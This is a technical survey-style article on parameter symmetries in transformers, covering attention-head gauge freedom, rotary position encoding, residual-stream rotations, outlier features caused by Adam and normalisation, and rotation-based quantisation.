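For any invertible d_k-by-d_k matrix M, replacing W_Q by W_QM and W_K by W_KM⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse, leaves every score unchanged, because the product W_QMM⁻¹W_Kᵀ equals W_QW_Kᵀ. Similarly, for any invertible d_v-by-d_v matrix N, replacing W_V by W_VN and W_O by N⁻¹W_O leaves the head's output unchanged. The weights a_ij are scalars, so N passes through the average and cancels with N⁻¹.

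The new matrices have the same shapes as the old ones, so both changes are symmetries that preserve the architecture. Each head has its own M and N, and hence its own copies of GL(d_k) and GL(d_v). Reordering the heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged, since the layer only adds up their outputs. Zhao and colleagues list all three kinds of symmetry in their survey, and *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) compares this redundancy with the one in particle physics.

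For example, let q = (1, 2), k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1), and let M be the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] from the toy network. The query becomes (1, 3) and the keys become (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The dot products of the query with the keys are still 1 and 2, but the cosine between the two keys changes from 0 to −0.71, and the cosine between the query and the first key changes from 0.45 to 0.32. The query transforms like a writing direction, and the keys transform like reading directions.

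Many implementations also add biases to the queries, keys and values, and M and N must then act on the biases too. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that two of these biases are redundant for simpler reasons. A key bias b adds the same number, q_i·b, to all the scores of token i, which doesn't change the softmax output. Because the attention weights sum to 1, a value bias adds the same vector to every output, and the layer's output bias can absorb it. In Morrow's training runs on a small GPT-style model, the gradient for the key bias was zero up to rounding error.

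### Whether anything else is allowed

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that this list is complete for almost all weights of an attention layer without biases. They assume that d_k and d_v are at most d, that every W_QW_Kᵀ has rank d_k and every W_VW_O has rank d_v, and that no two heads in a layer have the same W_QW_Kᵀ. If two such layers with the same number of heads give the same output for every sequence of every length, then one can turn the first layer into the second by reordering its heads and applying a suitable M and N to each.

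The harder half of the proof shows that if the outputs of several heads add up to zero for every input, and their products W_QW_Kᵀ are all different, then every W_VW_O must be zero. When two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a combined layer whose output is always zero. A head whose W_QW_Kᵀ had no match in the other layer would then need W_VW_O = 0, which the rank condition rules out. The heads of the two layers therefore pair off, and both products are equal within each pair.

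The other half of the argument is linear algebra. If W_QW_Kᵀ = W′_QW′_Kᵀ and both sides have rank d_k, the columns of W_Q and W′_Q span the same space, so W′_Q = W_QM for exactly one invertible M. Substituting this gives W_Q(W_Kᵀ − MW′_Kᵀ) = 0. Since the columns of W_Q are independent, the bracket is zero, so W′_K = W_KM⁻ᵀ. The same argument applies to W_V and W_O.

Weights that violate the theorem's conditions can have extra symmetries. If W_Q is zero, all scores are zero and W_K can be anything. If two heads have the same W_QW_Kᵀ, they have the same attention weights, so one can mix all 2d_v coordinates of their concatenated value vectors. That raises the value-output freedom of the pair from 2d_v² dimensions to 4d_v². Random initial weights almost never have either defect. Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, call a symmetry group maximal if it accounts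 for every pair of equivalent parameterisations outside an exceptional set on which some polynomial in the weights is zero. In their example, f(x) = abx, the exceptional set is ab = 0.

Wang and Wang (2026) derive the same group in the workshop paper *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*. They assume full column rank and a condition called head-wise attention controllability, which, as its name suggests, concerns how much inputs can change each head's attention. They tested pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, while transformations from outside it produced large errors. These tests are good evidence that the algebra holds in real implementations. They are weaker evidence that the group is maximal, because testing some outside transformations can't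 rule out others that preserve the outputs. Support for maximality therefore rests on the proofs.

The result is less certain for a whole model than for one attention layer. Wang and Wang state that the group of the full model is the product of the groups of its layers. But most GPT-style models apply LayerNorm before attention, which subtracts from each vector the mean of its entries and then rescales it. If we ignore LayerNorm's learned scale and bias, the entries of x_i sum to zero, so adding the same row vector to every row of W_Q changes no query. This changes W_QW_Kᵀ, which no M can do. The theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues is unaffected because it requires agreement on all inputs, including those that LayerNorm never produces. Tran, Bui and colleagues write in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that they know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of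 a deep model.

### Counting the redundancy

Each head has d_k² + d_v² redundant dimensions, one for each entry of M and N. With 12 layers of 12 heads of width 64, this makes

144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648.

This agrees with Wang and Wang's figure of "over 1.1 million" for a transformer with 110 million parameters. It is about 1% of all the parameters, and 1/24 of the 28.3 million weights in the attention matrices.

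Morrow shows that if H heads share the width d equally, 1/(2H) of the attention weights are redundant, which gives 1/24 for 12 heads. A single head of width 768 in each layer would use the same number of weights, but half of them would be redundant. The usual explanation for why several heads work better than one is that they can attend to different things at once. Morrow suggests that this explanation is complicated by the redundancy, because splitting a layer into heads also leaves more parameters that can affect the output. This is a reasonable confound to raise, although Morrow does not measure how much of the benefit it accounts for.

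### Rotary position encoding

Attention as described so far depends on word order only through the vectors x_i. The original transformer therefore added to each x_i a fixed vector for its position. Tran, Bui and colleagues note that this doesn't change the symmetry group, because it only shifts the inputs and the formula for attention stays the same.

Most recent language models instead use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It divides the d_k coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotation speed varies across planes, from one radian per token down to roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the two positions only through the distance n between them, so the score now contains W_QR_nW_Kᵀ, where R_n rotates each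 plane by n times its speed.

The matrix R_n stands between M and M⁻¹ and can prevent them from cancelling. The scores stay the same only if MR_nM⁻¹ = R_n for every n, or in other words if M commutes with all the rotations. To find such matrices, write the point (x, y) in each plane as the complex number z = x + iy. The part of M that maps plane b to plane a then has the form z ↦ αz + βz̄, where z̄ is x − iy. Let φ_a and φ_b be the speeds of the two planes. Rotating before this map must give the same result as rotating after it, which requires

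α(e^{iφ_b} − e^{iφ_a}) = 0 and β(e^{−iφ_b} − e^{iφ_a}) = 0.

For two different planes, the speeds differ and neither bracket is zero, so α = β = 0 and M cannot mix the planes. Within one plane, the first bracket is zero and the second is not, so α is free and β = 0. M can therefore only multiply each plane by a nonzero complex number, which rotates and scales it.

Each complex number has two real parameters and there are d_k/2 planes, so the query-key freedom of a head shrinks from d_k² dimensions to d_k. R_n does not come between W_V and W_O, so their freedom stays the same. For a model with RoPE and the same shape as before, the total is

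144 × (64 + 4,096) = 599,040.

Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that this smaller group is again maximal. They assume that all four matrices of each head have full rank, that no head's W_QR_nW_Kᵀ is zero at any distance, and that no two heads have the same W_QR_nW_Kᵀ at all distances. They also conclude that attention with RoPE represents a strictly larger class of functions, and offer this as a reason for its popularity. The class does have a higher dimension, since fewer parameters are redundant, but it does not contain the class that plain attention represents. A plain head can have nonzero scores that do not depend on the distance between tokens, and a head with RoPE cannot. The higher dimension also does not show that the additional functions are useful.

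RoPE thus singles out a set of two-dimensional planes, but no axes within them. Suppose that in one plane a query has components (3, 4) and a key has components (2, 0). If we rotate both by a quarter turn, double the query and halve the key, we get (−8, 6) and (0, 1). Their dot product is still 6, the product of their lengths is still 10, and the angle between them is the same. We can therefore meaningfully ask how much one plane contributes to a score, or whether a head relies on fast or slow planes, but not what the first coordinate of a plane responds to.

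The remaining freedom can still make gradients misleading. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that, with or without RoPE, multiplying a head's queries by any positive number c and dividing its keys by c leaves the function unchanged. As with a ReLU neuron, this rescaling changes the size of the gradients, so it can change a ranking of heads by gradient size. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which like *PrismQuant* rotates a model's internal numbers before storing them at low precision, uses the rotations between W_V and W_O but not the planar rotations between W_Q and W_K, because these have too few parameters to help much with extreme values.

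Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Every head in a group must then use the same M and N. Morrow calculates the effect for the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta with 64 query heads of width 128 in 8 groups. Without RoPE, grouping reduces the query-key redundancy of a layer from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072. Adding RoPE reduces it further to 1,024.

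### Orbits as fibres

A second workshop paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), describes the same freedom in the language of gauge theory. Each orbit is a fibre, the parameter space is a bundle of these fibres, and the quotient is the space of distinct functions. This description requires that only the identity transformation leaves a parameterisation unchanged. It also requires a technical condition that keeps neighbouring orbits apart. Both conditions hold when the weights are not degenerate.

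The function f(x) = abx illustrates the main ideas. At a = 2 and b = 3, the orbit is the curve ab = 6, and the direction along it is (2, −3). Moving in this direction only relabels the network. The orbit alone does not determine how to divide other motions into relabelling and real change. A connection determines this division by choosing, at every point, which directions count as free of relabelling. Geometers call these directions horizontal. Wang and Wang choose the directions perpendicular to the orbit, here (3, 2).

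This is a choice, since it relies on the ordinary dot product between weight vectors. Doubling a and halving b takes us to the point (4, 1.5) and turns the direction (3, 2) into (6, 1), but the perpendicular direction at the new point is (1.5, 4). The same motion therefore counts as free of relabelling in one parameterisation but not in another. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, likewise say that the choice of metric on the weights is not canonical and that it affects the training dynamics that result from removing motion along the orbits.

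The Fisher metric avoids the dot product between weights by measuring how much the model's predictions change. *Dead Directions* (2026) defines it as the average of ggᵀ, where the column g contains the derivatives of the log-probability of the data with respect to the weights. The probabilities do not change along an orbit, so the derivative in that direction is zero and the direction has length zero. In the example, suppose the prediction is abx plus noise of variance 1, and x² averages 1. The Fisher metric at (2, 3) is then [[9, 6], [6, 4]]. The squared length of (2, −3) is 0. The squared length of (3, 2) is 169, so its length is 13, which is the rate at which ab changes in that direction.

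The Fisher metric is not strictly a metric on parameter space, because it assigns zero length to some nonzero vectors. This is a problem for natural gradient descent, a training method that inverts the Fisher metric. The problem disappears on the quotient, which has no redundant directions. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for shallow networks, a metric of this type based on the outputs for a finite sample defines a unique metric on the quotient. Wang and Wang use their connection to translate a natural gradient step on the quotient back into a change of weights.

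### What the geometry adds

In plain attention, the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O are invariant and, by the maximality theorem, complete up to the order of the heads. Fibre bundles therefore add nothing to an analysis of what a fixed head computes. They are also unnecessary for testing whether two plain attention layers are equivalent. *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes a test that combines the curvature of the quotient with algebraic invariants, but for a single plain attention layer it is enough to compute the two products for every head and match them up.

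Geometry is more useful for describing how the weights change. Suppose the weights move without any relabelling, as the connection defines it, until the head computes its original function again. Wang and Wang show that the weights can end up at a different point on the same orbit from where they started, and that this point depends on the path they took.

Motion perpendicular to the orbits keeps the matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K constant, much as |w|² − a² stays constant for a ReLU neuron. This limits how far W_Q and W_K can move along their orbit. If the matrix is zero at the start, so that W_Q and W_K are balanced, a head that returns to its original orbit can be rotated but not stretched.

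François and Ravera worry that training wastes effort by moving along orbits. This is wrong for the gradient itself, as *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) explains. The loss is constant along an orbit, so its gradient is perpendicular to the orbit and there is nothing to remove. For the query and key matrices, this amounts to the identity

W_Qᵀ(∂L/∂W_Q) = (∂L/∂W_K)ᵀW_K,

which *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) derives by elementary matrix calculus. *Directions That Don't Drift* also checked the point numerically, and found that 0.00% of the gradient lay along joint rotations of W_Q and W_K. If one wrongly treats separate rotations of the two matrices as symmetries, the figure is 23.80%, and removing that part would discard useful gradient.

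The worry is more serious for optimisers that do not follow the gradient exactly. Morrow trained a small character-level model on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps. Plain gradient descent kept the size of W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K nearly constant, but AdamW, a variant of Adam, let it drift. Morrow then repeated the AdamW run, moving every head back to a balanced point on its orbit every 200 steps. This hardly changed the loss, so correcting the drift brought little benefit, at least in this small model.

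### Replacing the matrices by their products

François and Ravera propose removing the redundancy by describing a transformer using only invariant quantities. For a head, these quantities are the same two products. But they list the symmetry group of the queries and keys as O(d_k), whereas the other papers have GL(d_k).

The reason is that François and Ravera apply the same matrix S to queries and keys, which preserves the dot product of every query and key only if S is a rotation or reflection. They correctly say that a more general S would need a compensating change of metric, but W_K can absorb that change, which gives the pair M and M⁻ᵀ. In effect, they treat queries and keys as two vectors in one space with a fixed dot product, whereas the larger group corresponds to treating a key as a linear function applied to queries.

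O(64) has 2,016 dimensions and GL(64) has 4,096, so dividing by the smaller group leaves 2,080 redundant dimensions per head, or 299,520 for 144 heads. For example, multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 changes no output, but no rotation rescales the matrices this way. Different points of their quotient can therefore represent the same function, though each was intended to represent a distinct one. Their invariant is unaffected because W_QW_Kᵀ stays the same under all of GL(d_k).

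Training the products directly would be awkward. In the GPT-2 example, W_QW_Kᵀ is a 768-by-768 matrix with 589,824 entries, while W_Q and W_K together have 98,304. The product also has rank at most 64, and François and Ravera note that direct training would have to enforce this limit throughout or accept a different class of models. They describe their work as a conceptual framework and report no benchmarks.

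### Coordinates and singular vectors

Without RoPE, a single coordinate of a query has no meaning by itself, because a choice of M can turn the first coordinate into any nonzero linear combination of all 64. The same is true of keys, and of values with or without RoPE. A ReLU neuron, by contrast, has a well-defined boundary. The head does determine the 64-dimensional space of directions that its queries read from, the corresponding spaces for its keys and values, and the space that W_O writes into.

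The singular value decomposition of a product gives individual directions for a head. For W_VW_O, it is a sum of terms σuvᵀ, each of which reads the input along the direction u and writes along the direction v with strength σ. The vectors u are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors v. Since M and N do not affect the products, they do not affect these directions.

The decomposition also provides a gauge fixing for W_QW_Kᵀ. Let U and V contain the vectors u and v as columns, and let Σ be the diagonal matrix of singular values. The choice W_Q = UΣ^{1/2} and W_K = VΣ^{1/2} has the correct product and is balanced. It also has the smallest sum of squared weights on the orbit, which is twice the sum of the singular values. Rotating the queries and keys together leaves this sum unchanged, as in the linear toy network, so the axes come from the extra requirement that W_QᵀW_Q be diagonal,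 which is a human convention. Even then, as Morrow notes, one can reorder the terms and flip the signs of u and v together.

The convention fails when two singular values are equal, because rotating the two vectors u and the two vectors v together leaves the product unchanged. François and Ravera describe the same ambiguity for a decomposition of the token vectors. In practice, nearly equal singular values are also a problem. The matrix [[3.01, 0], [0, 2.99]] has singular vectors along the coordinate axes, while those of [[3, 0.01], [0.01, 3]] lie on the diagonals. Both matrices have singular values 3.01 and 2.99, and no entry differs by more than 0.01, but their singular vectors differ by 45 degrees. When the values are this close, only the plane that the two vectors span is stable enough to interpret.

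With RoPE, W_QW_Kᵀ gives the query-key scores only at distance zero. At other distances, the scores come from W_QR_nW_Kᵀ, which generally has different singular vectors. The matrix M that would turn the singular vectors into coordinates usually does not commute with R_n, so this change of basis re-describes the head but is not a symmetry. Splitting the score by rotation plane is more natural. Each plane contributes two fixed matrices, one multiplied by the cosine of the plane's rotation angle and the other by the sine. These matrices are invariant, and together they give the scores at every distance.

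Singular vectors also depend on a metric, because the decomposition requires the vectors u to be perpendicular to each other, and likewise the vectors v. For an attention head, these vectors lie in the space of the token vectors x_i, so they are only as well defined as the angles in that space.

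## The residual stream

An attention head's singular vectors lie in the space of the token vectors, so the angles between them depend on the metric of that space. In most transformers, the normalisation step before each layer provides a metric.

### Reading, writing and adding

A transformer starts by looking up an embedding for each token. Every layer then reads the token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, and the running sum is the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which apply a network with one hidden layer of neurons to each token separately. If we write vectors as columns again and ignore normalisation for the moment, both kinds of layer turn h into

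h + B f(Ah),

where A reads from the stream, B writes to it and f is whatever happens in between. In an attention layer, A stands for the query, key and value matrices, B for the output matrix, and f also uses what the layer reads from other tokens. After the last layer, the unembedding U turns h into a score for each possible next token.

For any invertible D, we can replace each embedding e by De, every A by AD⁻¹, every B by DB, and U by UD⁻¹ without changing the scores. If the stream is Dh before a layer, the layer reads AD⁻¹Dh = Ah, as before, and adds DB f(Ah). The stream is then D(h + B f(Ah)), so every later vector is also D times its old value, and the D⁻¹ in UD⁻¹ cancels this factor at the output. Elhage and colleagues describe this symmetry for any full-rank linear map.

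The whole model must share one D because all layers add to the same vector. A head can have its own M and N, since nothing outside the head uses its queries or values. Van Nierop shows that each layer could have its own rotation if the architecture included an extra matrix on every skip connection, the path that carries h past a layer unchanged. Standard transformers have no such matrices, so using separate rotations would mean re-describing the model in a different architecture.

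### Which maps normalisation allows

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in recent language models, divides h by the root mean square of its entries, |h|/√d, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains treat coordinates separately, but we can fold them into A and set them all to 1, because multiplying by the gains and then by A is the same as multiplying by a single matrix.

What remains is division by length. After the change of coordinates, a layer reads

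AD⁻¹ · √d Dh/|Dh| = √d Ah/|Dh|

instead of √d Ah/|h|. For the matrix D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] from the toy network, |Dh| equals |h| when h = (1, 0), but is √2 times as large when h = (0, 1). The layer's input is then correct for one vector and 29% too small for the other, and no fixed matrix can correct an error that depends on h. The error disappears only if |Dh| is the same multiple of |h| for every h, which makes D a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a rescaling of the whole stream. (In practice, implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes even the rescaling inexact.)

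The full-rank statement allows too much freedom for a transformer with RMSNorm. A general invertible matrix D re-describes the same computation but doesn't preserve the architecture, because the normalisation step would need a different formula for length. Apart from overall scale, the transformations that preserve the architecture form the orthogonal group O(d), and they leave cosines between stream vectors unchanged. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix Q is its transpose, so reading and writing directions transform in the same way and the cosine between them is also unchanged.

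This holds for vectors taken before the gains. Suppose two stream vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0, and the gains are (2, 1). Applying the gains makes the vectors proportional to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Folding the gains into A returns the cosine to 0 without changing the function.

GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and so removes the part of h along the vector of all ones. Van Nierop therefore allows only rotations that leave this vector fixed, a family with (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 dimensions. For the smallest GPT-2, this family has 293,761 dimensions. The attention heads add 1,179,648, for a total of 1,473,409 redundant dimensions.

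Van Nierop notes that the full group may be larger. It is, because every LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so we can also add the same number to every coordinate of h, where that number is a linear function of h, as long as the resulting map is invertible. For example, one such map adds five times the sum of the first and third coordinates to every coordinate. It sends h₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0) to (6, 4, 5, 5) and h₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1) to (5, 5, 6, 4). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98, although LayerNorm's output for each vector is unchanged. In a LayerNorm model, the cosine between two stream vectors is therefore well defined only after subtracting each vector's mean.

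### Outlier coordinates

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the coordinate axes to be special. Suppose the distribution of initial weights is the same in every direction, and rotating the starting point of training rotates the result in the same way. Then every rotated copy of a trained network is exactly as likely as the network itself. A large component of h should point in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its length to a typical coordinate. At a width of d = 1,280, a component of length 60 would add about 1.7 to a typical coordinate.

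In trained transformers, by contrast, Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage and colleagues reproduced this in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They counted a value as an outlier if its size exceeded 6, and tested the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier, and the number was higher in later layers.

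To avoid relying on a threshold, they also used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. They calculated the kurtosis of the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens. One can draw a random direction in a high-dimensional space by sampling each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and then fixing the vector's length. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates of their sum should therefore look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. A single large outlier raises the kurtosis far above 3. If 1,279 coordinates come from a standard normal distribution and the last one is 60, the kurtosis is about 700.

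The measured kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same vectors, it fell to almost exactly 3. Kurtosis can detect a preference for particular axes because it is not invariant under O(d).

The kurtosis can be 3 even if the residual stream has privileged axes. This would happen if each axis carried its own feature and the features were normally distributed. Elhage and colleagues mention this exception but consider it unlikely, because they expect many features to be zero most of the time.

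They then tested whether LayerNorm caused the outliers, since its mean subtraction and its gains both depend on the axes. They trained a model with neither, using RMSNorm with one learned scale for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the residual stream of the trained RMSNorm model by multiplying its weights by a random rotation. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

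Precision could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and the inverse when it writes back. The layers therefore compute in different coordinates from those the stream uses to carry information between them. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation.

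Both models learned as well as the baseline, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. But in the shared-rotation model, the outliers reappeared in the layers' common coordinates, with tails about as heavy as in the baseline. In the other model, the vectors entering the layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. So the axes come from the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, and large outliers develop only when many layers share coordinates.

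That pointed to Adam, which keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. Elhage and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination. They knew of no other remaining operation that depended as strongly on the axes, but they left open the possibility of another mechanism.

### Testing Adam

A direct test is to change the optimiser, as Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) did with 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models in *From Attention to Activation*. They compared Adam with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's update, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's calculation to the rotated gradient and rotates the resulting update back. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

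| Optimiser | Gains in RMSNorm | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one for all coordinates | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one for all coordinates | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one for all coordinates | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one for all coordinates | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one for all coordinates | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

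The SGD models needed eight times as much training, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. OrthoAdam provides a more convincing comparison because it keeps Adam's speed and changes only the coordinates in which it calculates updates.

The last row shows that Adam is not the only possible cause of the outliers. Separate gains also act on each coordinate individually, and with them the outliers return even under OrthoAdam. Either Adam or separate gains seems to be enough to cause outliers, which is compatible with the earlier LayerNorm experiment that removed the gains but kept Adam.

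All the models in the table use a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1. With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam and a single gain gave a kurtosis of 323. In Kaul and colleagues' main experiments, the outliers that remained under these conditions were mostly on the first token, where many heads put most of their attention when no token is relevant. This result is hard to explain by symmetry alone. The softmax can make a vector large, but some other part of the training must have aligned it with an axis, because the softmax receives only scores, which a rotation of the stream leaves unchanged.

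*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) gives an identity that helps separate size from alignment. Let X be a matrix with a row for each of n tokens and a column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The squared entries of XXᵀ and of XᵀX have the same sum. The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between tokens, which stay the same when the coordinates are rotated. The diagonal entries of XᵀX are the total squared activations of each coordinate, and their squares add up to n²d times a version of kurtosis. This kurtosis ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally active, to d, when only one is active. The rest of the sum comes from correlations between coordinates.

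If all tokens have the same vector, for instance, the sum is n²d². The kurtosis is d if that vector lies along an axis, but 1 if it is (1, 1, …, 1), in which case almost all of the sum comes from off-diagonal terms. A rotation turns one case into the other. So similar token vectors make large outliers possible, but something else must determine whether they occur along the axes.

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, He and colleagues found the most extreme outliers in the layer where the tokens' vectors were most alike. There, the average cosine between the vectors exceeded 0.8 and the kurtosis exceeded 1,000. This link may explain why architecture affects outliers even where it favours no axis. Outliers appeared with every kind of normalisation that He and colleagues tried, including one without gains, but became much smaller when they removed normalisation and compensated in other ways.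 *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also reports milder outliers in models that replace softmax attention with linear attention. Their kurtosis was below 10, while a softmax transformer's spiked above 30.

He and colleagues also varied the optimiser. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, the kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP, which applies the same calculation along axes derived from the gradients. Without normalisation, the figures were 12.0 and 1.2. He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers arise when normalisation interacts with an optimiser that rescales weights one by one.

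### Why coordinate-wise rules break the symmetry

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that an update rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the gradient cannot commute with all rotations. In two dimensions, a zero gradient is unchanged by every rotation, so its update (φ(0), φ(0)) must be too, which means φ(0) = 0. Now rotate the gradient (a, 0) by an angle θ to get (a cos θ, a sin θ). The first entry of the update is φ(a cos θ) if we rotate before applying the rule, and φ(a) cos θ if we rotate afterwards. These must be equal for every θ, and a cos θ takes every value between −a and a, so φ must be linear.

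Adam's first step depends approximately only on the sign of each gradient entry. Up to a common factor, the gradient (1, 0) produces the step (1, 0). Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which produces the step (1, 1), whereas rotating the original step would give (0.71, 0.71). Reordering the gradient's coordinates or flipping their signs still changes the step in the same way. These operations form the symmetry group of a tanh layer, so Adam reduces O(d) to that group.

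Singh also characterises the rules that do respect rotations. If such a rule depends only on the current gradient matrix G, and a rotation Q turns G into GQ, the update must have the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any function that returns a matrix. Gradient descent, with H constant, is the simplest example. Another is the basic step of Muon, an optimiser now common in large training runs. This step takes the gradient's singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with UVᵀ, setting every nonzero singular value to 1. Rotating the gradient on either side rotates this update in the same way.

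To see whether the difference matters, Singh ran nine optimisers on matrix sensing, the task of recovering a matrix from random measurements. The matrix was 40-by-40 with rank 3, and the optimisers had to recover it as a product of two larger-than-necessary factors. Many products fit the measurements perfectly, so the optimiser determines which one training finds. At their best learning rates, the four optimisers that respect rotations between the factors (gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and an Adam with one shared scale for all weights) had relative errors of at most 0.313. The five coordinate-wise optimisers (Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and a momentum version of sign descent) had errors of at least 0.337.

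Rotation symmetry only partly explains the differences between these optimizers. In larger problems, Shampoo with a fixed setting did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, and the sign method recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed slowly enough. Singh also tested a version of Adam that respects rotations but still gives each row of a factor its own scale. It closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam (0.570) and Adam with one shared scale (0.201). Most of Adam's disadvantage on this task therefore comes from its uneven step sizes and would remain even if it respected rotations.

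Singh tested the symmetry in attention by training pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started with the same function, but one had a random rotation applied to the queries and keys of every head. Both saw the same data in the same order. With Adam, their outputs differed after one step by four orders of magnitude more than those of a control pair that differed by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56% relative to their size. Rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change these products, so the two models had moved to different orbits and no longer computed the same attention scores. With SGD, the pairs stayed as close as the control.

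Singh's rotations act inside a head or between two factors, while a rotation of the residual stream acts on every matrix that reads from or writes to it. The proof still holds for the stream because it applies to each matrix separately. However, the proof does not explain why the broken symmetry leads to a few huge coordinates rather than a weaker alignment with the axes.

### Whether Muon removes the outliers

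If coordinate-wise updates create the outlier axes, Muon might remove them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution has a value of zero.

The figure was 1,819 with Adam. Replacing Adam with Muon in the usual way, which still trains the embeddings with Adam because Muon requires a lot of computation for such large matrices, lowered it only to 1,575. Training the embeddings with Muon as well lowered it to 361. The separate gains of RMSNorm are a likely source of the remaining preference for axes.

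Park and colleagues preferred to keep Adam for the embeddings and made two other changes. They replaced the gains with a single scale, and they inserted one trainable matrix between the embeddings and the stream and another before the unembedding, so that Adam no longer updates the embeddings along the axes of the stream. After training, one can multiply these matrices into the embedding and unembedding matrices. Either change alone left substantial outliers, with excess kurtoses of 67 and 703. Both together gave an excess kurtosis of 0.04, and the outliers did not appear in a longer run on a trillion tokens.

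So Muon alone does not remove the outlier axes, but removing every step that handles the stream's coordinates one at a time can eliminate them. The ablation largely addresses the warning in *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) against crediting the optimiser with the effect of the architectural changes. It also explains why evidence on Muon alone is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon in a later stage of training and found slightly lower kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks but slightly higher on another.

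In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that Muon spreads hidden states more evenly over perpendicular directions than Adam does. They measure this with effective rank, which doesn't change under rotation and so can't show whether those directions are the coordinate axes.

### Rotating a model to compress it

Quantisation saves memory and computing time by storing each of a model's numbers in only a few bits. It rounds each coordinate separately, so two networks that compute exactly the same function before quantisation can differ greatly afterwards.

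Suppose we round each entry of the vector (70, 1, −2, 3) to a multiple of a common step, using only whole-number multipliers from −7 to 7. The step has to be 10 to accommodate the 70, so the other three entries round to zero, giving (70, 0, 0, 0). If we first apply a Hadamard matrix, which is a rotation or reflection whose entries all have the same absolute value, the vector becomes (36, 32, 35, 37) and needs a step of only about 5.3. Rounding this vector and reversing the transformation gives about (71.4, 2.6, −2.6, 2.6), which reduces the total squared error from 14 to about 5.

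SliceGPT, an early method from 2024, uses the symmetry to shrink models. It rotates the stream so that its coordinates follow the directions of greatest variance, then deletes the coordinates with the least variance. The best rotation differs from layer to layer, so SliceGPT adds matrices to the skip connections, similar to those in van Nierop's re-description. QuaRot, from the same year, applies random Hadamard rotations before quantisation, and SpinQuant learns the rotations instead. As He and colleagues note, both need extra operations when the model runs. For example, a nonlinear function prevents the feed-forward neurons from being rotated freely, as the ReLU did in the toy network.

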